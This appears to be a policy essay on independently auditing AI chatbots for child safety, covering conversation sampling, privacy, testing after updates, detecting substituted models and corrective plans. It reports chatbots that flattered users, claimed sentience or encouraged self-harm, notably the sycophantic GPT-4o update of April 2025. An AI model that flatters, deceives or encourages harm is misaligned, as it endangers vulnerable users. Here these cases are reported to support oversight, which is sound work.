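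The study's large sample made its margins of error very small, but those margins don't account for mistakes by the AI models. The screening model missed just over 10 per cent of relevant conversations. More than 95 per cent of the second model's ratings were within one level of a person's rating, but this test is lenient. It counts "severe" and "moderate" as agreement, and the 1 in 1,300 figure depends on telling them apart.

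Sharma and colleagues also looked at each conversation in isolation. They could see that a user regretted following Claude's advice only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, so they consider their figures for actual harm a likely lower bound. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more positively than average. An auditor who started from complaints or negative ratings would therefore miss many of these conversations.

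*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied far fewer people in much greater depth. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them members of a support group. An AI model checked the messages for 28 kinds of behaviour. It found delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of the users' messages and chatbots misrepresenting themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of the chatbots' messages.

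These percentages don't measure how common such spirals are, because the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. The number of messages also overstates the amount of evidence. If the correlation between messages from the same user were 0.2, messages from 19 people would carry only as much information as about 95 independent ones. The researchers accounted for this clustering in their margins of error.

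Two of them also checked every message the AI model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages but only 82 of 133 violent ones. They read only a small sample of the unflagged messages, so nobody knows how many the model missed. After the suicidal messages, chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56.4 per cent of the time, and encouraged or enabled it 9.9 per cent of the time. For encouragement of violence, the paper gives 33.3 per cent in one place and 17 per cent in another, so an auditor shouldn't rely on either figure.

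The study is more useful for showing how a spiral develops. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Adam's Law covers romantic interest towards children, so an auditor could search for the same pattern in the invented operator's log.

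Newer research links conversations to information about the people who had them. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) compared 195 participants who scored 10 or more on a depression questionnaire with 571 who scored lower. On average, mental health was the subject of 5.7 per cent of the first group's conversations and 3.1 per cent of the second's. An auditor who read only mental health conversations would therefore miss most of what people with symptoms of depression discussed with ChatGPT. The comparison doesn't establish whether ChatGPT made anyone's depression better or worse.

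### Reading private conversations lawfully and safely

Someone who reads a sample of these conversations will learn about teenagers' illnesses, families and sex lives. Which privacy law applies depends partly on where the users live. The auditor and operator should agree on the legal basis for reading the conversations before anyone opens the log.

*Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (Anthropic, 2026) describes European and British tests of whether data is anonymous. Draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board treat data as anonymous only if nobody can single out a person in it, link it to other records about that person, or infer anything specific about them. The UK's Information Commissioner asks whether a "motivated intruder", a competent person using any public source, could identify someone. A full conversation will often fail these tests,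 so an auditor should treat it as personal data even with the names removed.

Asking for consent is the most respectful approach, and many researchers use it. The participants in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), for example, chose whether to share their ChatGPT or Gemini histories and received payment. But volunteers may differ from other users. Suppose 5 per cent of the invented operator's users agree, but those who have had a harmful conversation agree half as often. The 5,000 or so volunteers would include two or three of the month's 100 affected users instead of five, and the auditor would underestimate the rate by half, however many volunteers it recruited. If parents must also agree, teenagers who talk to the chatbot about their parents may be especially likely to refuse. The auditor can look for this bias without reading anyone's messages by comparing volunteers with other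 users on hours of use and number of flags.

De-identification means removing names, addresses and other identifying details. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how much this hides. They collected ChatGPT histories from 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed messages in which users explicitly described themselves. An AI model still scored 0.86 at inferring users' countries and 0.76 at inferring their gender, where 1 is perfect. It also made large systematic mistakes, such as classifying half of the women as men. Knowing someone's country is far from enough to identify them, but the study shows that redacted conversations still contain many clues about their users.

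Redaction also destroys evidence. If software replaces "my swimming coach" with a blank, a reader may not realise that a girl is describing an adult who is grooming her. If it removes her age, the reader can't tell which rules apply. It's better to replace these details with general labels, such as "adult, sports coach" and "aged 13 to 15". The operator's safety team should also keep a key that links each conversation to an account, so that it can act if a reader comes across a child who is in danger now.

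Secure rooms let readers see more of the original text but slow their work. Researchers can also protect users by limiting what leaves the room. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, researchers received the data after automatic filters had removed identifying details, and they published only totals covering more than 200 users. That limit is sensible for research on general habits, but it would prevent an audit of the invented operator from reporting that 100 users had a harmful conversation in a month. Combining three months of data would get past the limit but hide which update caused the harm. An auditor could instead give small numbers to the regulator in confidence.

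Automated summaries let people outside the company study conversations without reading them. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) described in August, researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR wrote questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per group. The researchers received only descriptions of common patterns and the number of conversations in each. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but otherwise had no say in their findings. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

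Outsiders can't check Claude's answers against the conversations. Anthropic removed one question's results from Oxford's data because it strongly suspected that bad wording had made them misleading. It also warns that if a question asks Claude to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, so researchers should include an option such as "nothing notable". The tool was formerly called Clio, and Anthropic's page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says it never analyses a specific individual's behaviour. This protects users, but it also prevents the tool from following one teenager's decline over four months.

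A further problem in an audit is that the operator might be using its own model to evaluate its own product. Summaries are still a good way to decide where to look. The auditor should then read a few hundred of the original conversations in a secure room, including some that were summarized as harmless.

Deletion rules protect users from leaks and curious employees, but they also remove records needed to study change over time. Sharma and colleagues wanted to study trends over a year, but Anthropic no longer had ordinary conversations going back that far. They instead used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, which Anthropic keeps for longer. Disempowerment potential rose over the period, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

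The hypothetical operator could avoid this by setting aside a random 2,500 conversations each month in a sealed store, giving the auditor 30,000 by the end of the year. To help the auditor study harms that build up over time, it could also keep the full histories of 300 users chosen at random in January. It would need a legal basis for keeping these records and should tell users that it keeps them. If users can delete conversations themselves, the auditor should count how many sampled conversations are missing, since teenagers may be most likely to delete the ones that matter most to the audit.

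## Keeping the audit valid when the product is updated

An auditor who has read thousands of conversations knows how the examined versions of the chatbot behaved, but the operator may release a different version the following week. The invented operator will release 24 updates in the two years between regular audits under Adam's Law.

### What can change under the same name

The software behind a chatbot can change at any time while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a dated list of model changes, includes many such updates. In October 2025, OpenAI began routing many conversations with signs of acute distress to an updated GPT-5 Instant instead of the slower reasoning models that had been handling them. In January 2026, it changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the default personality more conversational. On 28 May, it changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant's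 replies, about three weeks after that model became ChatGPT's default.

Companies sometimes change a product by accident. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a reply at two settings, and unintentionally reduced it at a third. OpenAI corrected the mistake 25 days later.

Operators also change the product around the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* have entries for 14 days in October 2026. Many have little to do with safety, such as a new way to pay in Vietnam. But on 20 October OpenAI introduced locked chats, which disappear from the ordinary chat history and open with a PIN. If the invented operator copied this feature, a parent looking through a child's history could miss the most worrying conversations, even though the model had not changed.

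The invented operator's 24 updates might break down like this:

| What changes | Updates | How a change could harm a teenager |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 6 | A retrained model flatters users more |
| System prompt | 5 | After an instruction to be warmer, the chatbot stops suggesting that users talk to a friend |
| Memory | 2 | The chatbot starts to bring up old conversations about self-harm |
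| Filters | 4 | The crisis detector misses hints that it used to flag |
| Age detection | 1 | Some 15-year-olds count as adults and lose their protections |
| Routing | 2 | Conversations about suicide go to a cheaper model |
| Default settings | 4 | Break reminders appear less often |

A chatbot's behaviour can change without an update. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, analysed conversations from 110 people who talked weekly to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1 and remembered earlier sessions. Over four weeks, the chatbot asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. The users may have changed too, so memory isn't necessarily the cause. Still, an auditor comparing two versions should give the test accounts identical histories to avoid mistaking the effect of a longer history for that of an update.

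### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a harmful update is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company began releasing it on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

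The update combined several changes, including changes to memory and to how the model learned from user feedback. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model in training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

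The company watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The bad version had been live for up to five days.

OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it didn't announce it proactively. It later admitted that its release notes contained too little information, and concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release.

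These accounts are unusually candid, but OpenAI wrote them, and they include no estimate of how many users the update harmed. A regular audit every two years would almost certainly have missed the episode, because the version was live for less than 1 per cent of that time. An auditor who tested the update before release might also have missed the problem by relying on OpenAI's evaluations, but a simple test for excessive praise would have been much more likely to catch it.

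### When Adam's Law brings the auditor back

Adam's Law requires an extra audit before some updates, but the operator's own decisions determine which ones. The text on GovBuddy defines a substantial modification as any update that "materially changes" the chatbot's functionality or performance. The operator decides whether an update meets this definition and, if it does, must carry out a new risk assessment. The law requires the extra audit only if that assessment "shows an increased child safety risk".

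The operator's own assessment therefore decides whether an outsider checks the update. Under these rules, the GPT-4o update would probably not have led to an audit. OpenAI thought the change was subtle, so it might not have considered the update material. Even if it had, its evaluations showed no problem.

There are good reasons to let the operator decide. Its staff know what they changed and can assess an update in days, whereas even a limited audit takes weeks. If every material update needed an audit, the operator might delay safety repairs or save its changes for one large release that was harder to test. Under the Act, an update that makes the chatbot safer can go out without an audit, which also gives the operator a reason to remove a new risk before release. The operator must document its assessment, and the next auditor can ask to see it.

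The main objection is that the rule gives operators a reason to test less. An operator that tests thoroughly and finds a small increase in risk has to pay for an audit and postpone its release, while one that runs only a few public benchmarks may find nothing and release on time. The second operator has to justify its limited testing, but nobody outside the company has to accept the justification before the release.

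The Act also doesn't specify whether the operator should measure the increase in risk before or after mitigation, or compare the update with the previous version or the last audited one. Suppose each of the 24 updates makes harmful replies 3 per cent more likely than in the previous version. The operator could dismiss each increase as too small to measure, but harmful replies would be about twice as common by the next audit (1.03^24 ≈ 2.03).

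The trigger also appears to apply only after the first audit. That audit is due within eighteen months of the Act's main requirements taking effect, and the invented operator could release 18 updates in that time without an outside check.

It seems right to let the operator decide first whether an update is material, as long as the auditor can question that decision. An audit contract could require the operator to send the auditor a one-page explanation of every update, including those it considers immaterial, and let the auditor ask for tests within five working days. The operator could still release an urgent safety repair immediately and explain it afterwards.

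### Which of the 24 updates an auditor would see

Suppose the example operator considers 10 of its 24 updates material, and its risk assessments show an increased risk for two of those 10. The 24th update is minor and is live at the next regular audit.

| Rule | Updates tested before release | Other updates tested at regular audits | Updates never tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| An audit every two years | 0 | 1 | 23 |
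| An audit every year | 0 | 2 | 22 |
| Adam's Law | 2 | 1 | 21 |
| An audit before every update the operator considers material | 10 | 1 | 13 |
| Automated tests by the auditor on every update | 24 | 0 | 0 |

Earlier versions of the bill required annual audits. These would do little to keep an audit valid as the product is updated, but they are still valuable for matters that change more slowly, such as staffing.

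At the regular audit, the auditor can also read the documents on the other updates. The Act requires the operator to keep the documentation an auditor reasonably needs while the chatbot is in use and for five years afterward, but it doesn't expressly require a working copy of each version. If the operator rents its model, the supplier may have withdrawn the old one. The auditor can then read the test results from fourteen months ago but can't repeat the tests.

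### A register of versions

To know which version an audit covers, the auditor needs a register of everything that has gone live. For each update, the register should record:

- the dates and times when it started and ended, and the share of users who received it
- the digital fingerprint of the model file, or the supplier's exact version name
- the full system prompt and the settings for memory, filters, age detection and routing
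- the default settings for each age group
- who approved it, what they thought it would change, and why they did or didn't consider it material.

The share of users who receive a version matters because operators often test new versions on a small group first. If 2 per cent of the hypothetical operator's teenage users receive a trial version, it affects 2,000 people even if it never becomes the official product.

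Software should fill in the technical entries from the live system, because staff can record only the changes they know about. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's replies. The bugs went undetected for weeks and, at their worst, affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In three other incidents that year, rogue employees or a bad update exposed users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to a modified system prompt.

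A supplier's model name may not identify a specific version. Kirgis and colleagues got opposite results from the same model name two months apart. The operator should ask for a name that the supplier promises not to reuse for another version, and test whether the supplier keeps that promise.

### Regression tests on every update

A regression test repeats the same requests after each update to check whether anything has become worse. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends using a fixed set of test requests alongside a fresh set. The fixed set lets auditors compare versions, and the fresh set shows whether the operator has merely trained the chatbot to pass the old tests.

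*RADE* also proposes a simple measure of drift:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the kind of response that version t gives to request x, such as answering, refusing or referring the user to help. D is the share of requests for which the next version gives a different kind of response. Suppose both versions refer users to a crisis line in response to 1,000 of 2,000 test messages, but the next version drops the referral for 40 messages and adds one for 40 others. The referral rate hasn't changed, but D is 4 per cent, and clinicians can read those 80 messages. As *RADE* acknowledges, D misses changes in content when the kind of response stays the same. D could have been zero for GPT-4o in April 2025, if the model answered the same questions but with more flattery. Graders therefore also need to score the content of the replies.

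Chatbots' answers also vary when the product has not changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study in which unchanged versions of two models gave inconsistent answers 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time, so a drift of 4 per cent could be noise. Kaplan therefore recommends running a null test, which compares two runs of the same version to measure the noise, and stating the smallest change that the test can reliably detect.

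Suppose the invented operator's audited version responds properly in 95 per cent of 400 independent crisis tests. If an update reduced that rate to 90 per cent, another 400 tests would show a statistically significant drop only about three times in four. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 94 per cent, the auditor would need about 8,200 tests of each version. Using the same test messages for both versions can reduce this number considerably.

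Auditors should report results separately for each harm. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested eight model releases with harmful requests. Between older and newer GPT models, the success rate rose by 18 per cent for requests with images but fell by 4 per cent for text-only requests. A text-only test would have shown an improvement. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual study of coding tasks, also found problems in some categories that overall scores would have hidden.

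Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on bad medical advice and then tested their behaviour on unrelated questions. One of them could reason before answering, and it behaved normally with reasoning on even when three-quarters of its training examples were harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour steadily worsened as the share of harmful examples grew. Nobody knows whether this also happens with ordinary updates to large commercial models, but operators do shorten reasoning to save time or money, so an auditor should test the chatbot with and without reasoning.

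The auditor should keep its test questions secret so that the operator can't train the product on them. The operator should design its own release tests, because an auditor that designed them could break AB 1405's rule against evaluating its own work.

### Thresholds and expiry dates

The auditor and operator should agree before the first update on which results reopen the audit. For the invented operator, the contract might list:

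- a new base model, or any change to memory, age detection or the crisis detector for children
- a fall of three percentage points in proper crisis responses since the audited version
- a 20 per cent rise in complaints per 1,000 users that lasts two weeks
- any change to the live product that is missing from the register.

How large a change in an AI system should require a new certification is a matter of judgement. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus yet, and they warn auditors not to overreact to changes. Comparing each update with the audited version, rather than the previous version, prevents small declines from adding up unnoticed.

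Too many thresholds would produce false alarms. If the auditor tests for 20 kinds of harm after each of 24 updates, it makes 480 comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 24 of them, or one per update, would look significant even if nothing had changed. If the auditor repeated each test that raised an alarm on fresh questions and required a second significant result, it would expect only about one false alarm across all 24 updates.

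An auditor can reopen an audit without repeating all of it. If only the crisis detector changed, the auditor can retest the detector and keep the earlier conclusions about advertising.

Conclusions should also expire. Brundage and colleagues propose that each one list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that its status drop automatically when these change materially. Similarly, in aviation, an organisation that no longer meets the requirements because of a change must apply to amend its certificate. For the invented operator, the auditor might write: "This conclusion applies to version 14 with memory off for under-16s. It expires on 1 June 2029, or earlier if the operator replaces the model or changes the crisis detector." A conclusion about the company's governance could stay valid for a year or two, but one about the chatbot's tone might need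 confirming after every update.

An expired conclusion means that nobody independent has checked the current version of the product, not that the product has become unsafe. The operator should stop advertising the old result.

### Checking that the live model is the audited one

Suppliers sometimes serve a different model from the one they advertise. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared replies from commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models with replies from Meta's original files. At 11 of 31 services, the two sets of replies differed by more than chance would explain. A supplier might have compressed the model to save money, for example.

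Users' messages may go to a different model even if the live model file has the same fingerprint as the audited one, so the auditor should also test the service from outside. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that sends the same prompts to the live service and to a trusted copy, then ranks each live reply among many replies from the copy. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. An operator that owns its model could keep a sealed copy of the audited version for this test.

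Cheaper methods can run every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the letter "x" and records the probabilities the model assigns to possible first words or word fragments of its reply. Averaging these probabilities over repeated requests can reveal a change as small as one step of further training. The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Most remain unconfirmed because the providers they contacted either didn't reply or wouldn't give details. Only 23 per cent of the reachable services on a large marketplace supplied the probabilities the method needs.

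The 2026 method from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the model's replies. It looks for prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that it always picks the same word. The researchers send five such prompts three times each. If the model hasn't changed and the ties are exact, one prompt will give three identical replies by chance a quarter of the time, but all five will do so only about once in 1,000 checks. The researchers found lasting changes at 8 of 53 services in 23 days. One provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests to an entirely different model.

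These tests don't show whether a change is harmful. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that an honest provider's new system prompt can look like a substituted model. The auditor should therefore check the register before treating an alarm as a finding. The tests can also miss changes outside the model, such as a crisis detector that stops alerting reviewers.

A dishonest provider could try to cheat by recognising published test prompts and sending only those to the genuine model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) considers this case and describes a test that uses at most a few hundred words or word fragments of output. The auditor can make this cheating harder by writing new prompts and sending them through ordinary accounts at irregular times.

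### Continuous data and its cost

Testing before release can't predict everything that real users will do, so the auditor also needs data from the live product. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model after less than a week. The update was only meant to improve the length of replies, but OpenAI's automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content.

The hypothetical operator could send its auditor weekly counts of flagged conversations, late reviews, complaints and crisis referrals, broken down by version and age group. Nobody has to read a child's messages to compile these totals. If flags fell from 10,000 a month to 6,000 right after an update, a change in the detector would be a likelier explanation than a sudden improvement in teenagers' wellbeing. The figures should go directly from the operator's systems to the auditor so that nobody can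 alter them first. The auditor still has to sample conversations, because the counts won't reveal a rare harm that the detector misses.

At OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, hourly automated identity checks with the probability method would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. The method that needs only replies averaged about $0.52 a year per service, although the researchers had chosen cheap services.

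Human review costs much more. Having clinicians read 200 test conversations after each update, at ten minutes each and $150 an hour, would cost $5,000 per update, or $120,000 for 24 updates over two years. A separate audit for each update would cost $7.2 million at $300,000 per audit, the bottom of Brundage and colleagues' rough range for a basic audit. The continuous access they propose for the highest assurance levels would also cost millions. Automation could reduce the cost, but they expect that auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing power as the risks grow.

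For a chatbot operator, it makes more sense to use the cheaper combination of automated tests on every update, a clinician review of the changes, and a partial audit when a result crosses a threshold. The contract should fix the auditor's fee for the whole period in advance and require the operator to pay for reopened audits from money already set aside. Otherwise the auditor could earn more by raising false alarms, or the operator could save money by persuading the auditor to ignore a real problem.

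## Turning findings into a corrective plan with deadlines

Regular audits and tests on every update can leave an operator with dozens of findings at once. Adam's Law does not require the operator to fix them under a corrective plan, so the audit contract should require one. The operator and auditor need to agree on which findings are most urgent, what counts as a repair, and how to tell whether the repair worked.

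### Grading a finding by severity, reach and cause

Severity is the worst harm that could plausibly follow from the problem. Reach is the number of users it affects over a fixed period. Cause is the reason the gap exists. No standard scale exists for chatbots, but an auditor could start with something like this:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Confusion or annoyance | Distress or loss that the user can recover from | Death, serious injury or abuse |
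| Reach | Fewer than 10 users a month | 10 to 1,000 users a month | More than 1,000 users a month |
| Cause | One person's mistake | Staff don't operate a sound control | The control is missing or badly designed, or a manager accepted the risk |

It is better to let severity set the deadline and to use reach to rank findings of the same severity. If the auditor instead scored each from one to three and multiplied them, a rare fault that could contribute to a child's death would score three, the same as a confusing menu that annoys every user. If nobody knows the reach, the auditor should assume it is wide until the operator produces evidence that it isn't.

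The right repair depends on what caused the problem. If the invented operator's detector flags 10,000 conversations a month and weekend delays mean reviewers open 13 per cent of them late, about 1,300 conversations a month wait too long, some of them from teenagers who may be in danger. Hiring weekend reviewers would end the delays. But the delays lasted for months because one manager could postpone a safety hire without anyone else's approval. Unless the operator changes that too, a safety hire could be postponed again in the next budget.

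### Writing a correction that someone can check

A usable correction includes an owner, a deadline, an interim protection and a test of success. "Improve crisis handling by the summer" is too vague to count as a correction, because nobody could tell in September whether the operator had done it.

The owner of each repair should be one person with the budget and authority to make the change. If the repair requires engineers to delay a popular feature, the head of user safety can own it only if they have the authority to order the delay. The deadline should be a date, and severe findings should have two, one within days for the interim protection and a later one for the permanent repair.

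Interim protection is usually crude. The operator can switch off a feature, restore an older version or have people read conversations that software normally handles. OpenAI used another interim measure in April 2025, when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt late at night.

The auditor should write, or at least approve, the test for whether a repair has worked before the operator starts the repair. Otherwise the operator may choose a test that it already knows the repair will pass. The operator should design the repair itself, so that the auditor doesn't end up judging its own work.

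A corrective plan also has to address the cause of a problem as well as the instance that revealed it. Suppose a mother complains that the chatbot told her son to keep their conversations secret. The operator can fix the instance by apologising to the family and blocking that phrase. But if the behaviour came from a line in the system prompt about respecting users' confidences, the chatbot will soon give another boy the same advice in different words. To check this, the auditor can run the same 100 conversations with and without the line. If the advice appears only in the runs with the line, the operator has probably found the cause. It should then investigate why its release tests didn't catch the problem, and add conversations about secrecy to them.

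### Recommendations and refusals under the EU's Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's overall opinion uses the same three grades as its conclusions on individual obligations. A negative conclusion on one obligation makes the overall opinion negative, so readers have to look at the individual findings to learn whether the company mislabelled some adverts or failed to protect children.

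Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe for achieving compliance. Within one month of receiving the recommendations, the company must adopt an audit implementation report that sets out what it will do. It can refuse a recommendation, but must justify the refusal in that report and describe any alternative measures it has taken. The company must send the audit report and the implementation report to the regulators, and must publish both within three months of receiving the audit report, although it can redact confidential information.

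If these rules applied to the invented operator and its auditor reported on 1 December 2028, the implementation report would be due by 1 January 2029 and publication by 1 March.

Letting companies refuse an auditor's recommendation is sensible because the recommendation might not work, and a company that has to publish its reasons is less likely to refuse just because it is reluctant. But the one-month deadline is for writing the implementation report, not for finishing the repairs, and Article 37 doesn't require anyone to retest a repair before the next yearly audit.

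The Commission can demand more if it formally decides that a company has broken the Act's rules for the largest services. The company must then draw up an action plan that includes an independent audit of whether it carried out the plan's other measures. A fine can reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $500 million in turnover, that would be $30 million, ten times the maximum for a repeat violation under Illinois SB 315.

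ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to come under these audit rules. The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that it had classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The three services had four months to comply (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). There are now 28 designated services, and the threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU (Slaughter and May, 2026, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*). Most companion chatbots probably have far fewer users. A chatbot built into a designated platform can still come within that platform's audit, since the Commission's rules specify how auditors should examine chat functions that use language models.

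It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the audit will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the audit duty applies to ChatGPT's search function, whose 159.1 million EU users are only some of the people who use the product. They expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins supervising. One is how the designation applies when a teenager talks to ChatGPT about suicide for three hours and it never searches the web. An auditor could read the designation narrowly and leave that conversation out, so the audit report should state which uses of ChatGPT the auditor included and excluded.

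### The consent judgment between Meta and the states

A consent judgment is a settlement that a court enters as its own order. On 26 August 2026, eight days into a trial, a federal judge in California entered one between Meta and the states. Fifty-one attorneys general joined the settlement. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes the allegation that Meta designed Instagram and Facebook with harmful features that drive compulsive use. Meta denies the allegations.

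ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* explains that the independent auditor can access non-privileged information, systems, records and staff that are reasonably relevant to judging how Meta carries out the settlement. The terms specifically include raw data and internal communications, which OpenAI's embedded assessors reportedly can't read. The auditor reports its findings to a bipartisan committee of up to six attorney general offices, so the states don't have to rely on a summary written by the company.

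The settlement took effect on 27 August, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), and Meta has six months to make the product changes. The auditor's engagement begins two months after the effective date and ends 120 days after its fifth final report. If the auditor delivers one final report a year, its engagement will end in about early 2032. Most of Meta's obligations last for ten years, until August 2036, so the states would have to check compliance without this auditor for more than four years.

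Some obligations have precise tests of success. Meta, for example, has to limit how often it mistakes users under 18 for adults. Where it uses its own methods to estimate age, it may make this error for at most 7 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 in the first year and 5 per cent in the second. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the limits are 14 and then 10 per cent. An accredited third party tests each method every year. The error rates exclude teenagers who deliberately trick the system, so Meta could meet the limits even if many 14-year-olds passed as adults by using an older brother's face.

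Other targets are less strict. Meta must try to build a model that predicts which users are under 13. At the end of the first year, it sets its own "reasonably achievable" target for removing such users in the second, and it must explain any shortfall to the auditor. The process repeats for the third year. A company that sets its own target has a reason to set it low, but the auditor at least checks how Meta counts the accounts it removes, and reports the total to the states along with the target.

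These age-prediction models are the AI that the settlement most clearly covers. Auditors of a chatbot can copy the settlement's timetable and access terms, but they will need different tests because these models classify people rather than converse with them.

Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, reports that Meta whistleblowers and others consider the auditor a key part of the settlement, though nobody thinks the provision is perfect. Earlier that month, New Mexico won a court order against Meta without similar compliance terms.

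The settlement could also spread audits to other companies. About $5.3 billion of Meta's payments depend on Snap, TikTok and YouTube adopting comparable protections, with independent audits for at least five years. The same money also depends on the most profitable of them accepting comparable payments. The states therefore have a financial reason to seek audits of Meta's rivals.

People outside a settlement like Meta's can still sue the company. ComplexDiscovery points out that families and school districts might obtain the records Meta creates for its auditor, subject to the usual legal objections. This could make staff cautious about recording why a repair failed. Meta's agreement also contains no general order to keep evidence of compliance. A corrective plan should therefore specify which test results and decisions the operator has to keep, and for how long.

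### A monitor who can order audits

*Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more powerful overseer. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which connects research with technology policy, developed its framework with two other organisations. They reviewed nearly 100 remedies from court cases and settlements, including those against tobacco, opioid and e-cigarette companies, and consulted more than 60 people who work on cases against social media and AI companies.

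They recommend an independent monitor with staff from several fields, an adequate budget and a clear duty to report to the court or another authority. The monitor could open investigations, inspect internal records, interview employees, supervise outside auditors and influence what the company measures. Audits would follow the company's product development cycle. For the invented operator, this could mean a short check after every monthly update and a larger one when it replaces the model.

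Under this arrangement, a monitor who learns of a missed deadline in March can act without waiting for a yearly audit in December, but monitoring costs more than a yearly audit. The tobacco companies' 1998 settlement with the US states set aside more than $50 million for oversight. Monitors of US police departments often have broad powers, and the departments generally pay their fees. Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that these monitors have had uneven results.

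Their framework also helps auditors judge whether a proposed correction is likely to work. They prefer design changes and safer defaults to controls that users have to find and switch on, because few users do. They leave out remedies that rely mainly on users' consent, and they don't recommend staff training as a general remedy. Training is a standard part of FTC privacy settlements, but they found no evidence that it improves product design. An auditor should probably reject a response that consists only of a training course and a new control in the settings menu.

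They also want the company to stop rewarding staff for the behaviour that caused the harm. Settlements with opioid makers, for example, ended bonuses for increasing sales. At the invented operator, the person responsible for a repair meant to help lonely teenagers log off shouldn't earn a bonus for longer sessions.

The framework's advice on chatbots is fairly brief. It includes giving children a default version without features that mimic a human, and possibly limiting how a chatbot stores and uses memories within and between sessions. Courts could also ban replies that use emotional manipulation to keep a user talking. These are reasonable remedies for findings about dependence, but the framework has no thresholds for deciding when a reply is manipulative.

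Chapman and colleagues also suggest experiments that exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months, so that the company can measure the long-term effects. This would be a good way to find out whether break reminders reduce night-time use, but it would be indefensible for a repair to the crisis response, because the operator would knowingly leave some suicidal teenagers with the faulty version.

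The framework has some limits as evidence. A review of remedies shows what courts and companies have agreed to, but doesn't measure whether users became safer. One of the three organisations, Tech Justice Law, also represents people suing chatbot companies. Its recommendations may still be right, but defendants will have other views about how much monitoring is reasonable.

### A plan for failed crisis responses

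Suppose the operator's auditor runs 200 simulated conversations of 80 turns each. In each, a teenager says near the beginning that she wants to die and returns to the subject near the end. In 12 of them, the chatbot fails by either leaving out the crisis line when she returns to the subject or answering a question about suicide methods. The failure rate is 6 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 10 per cent.

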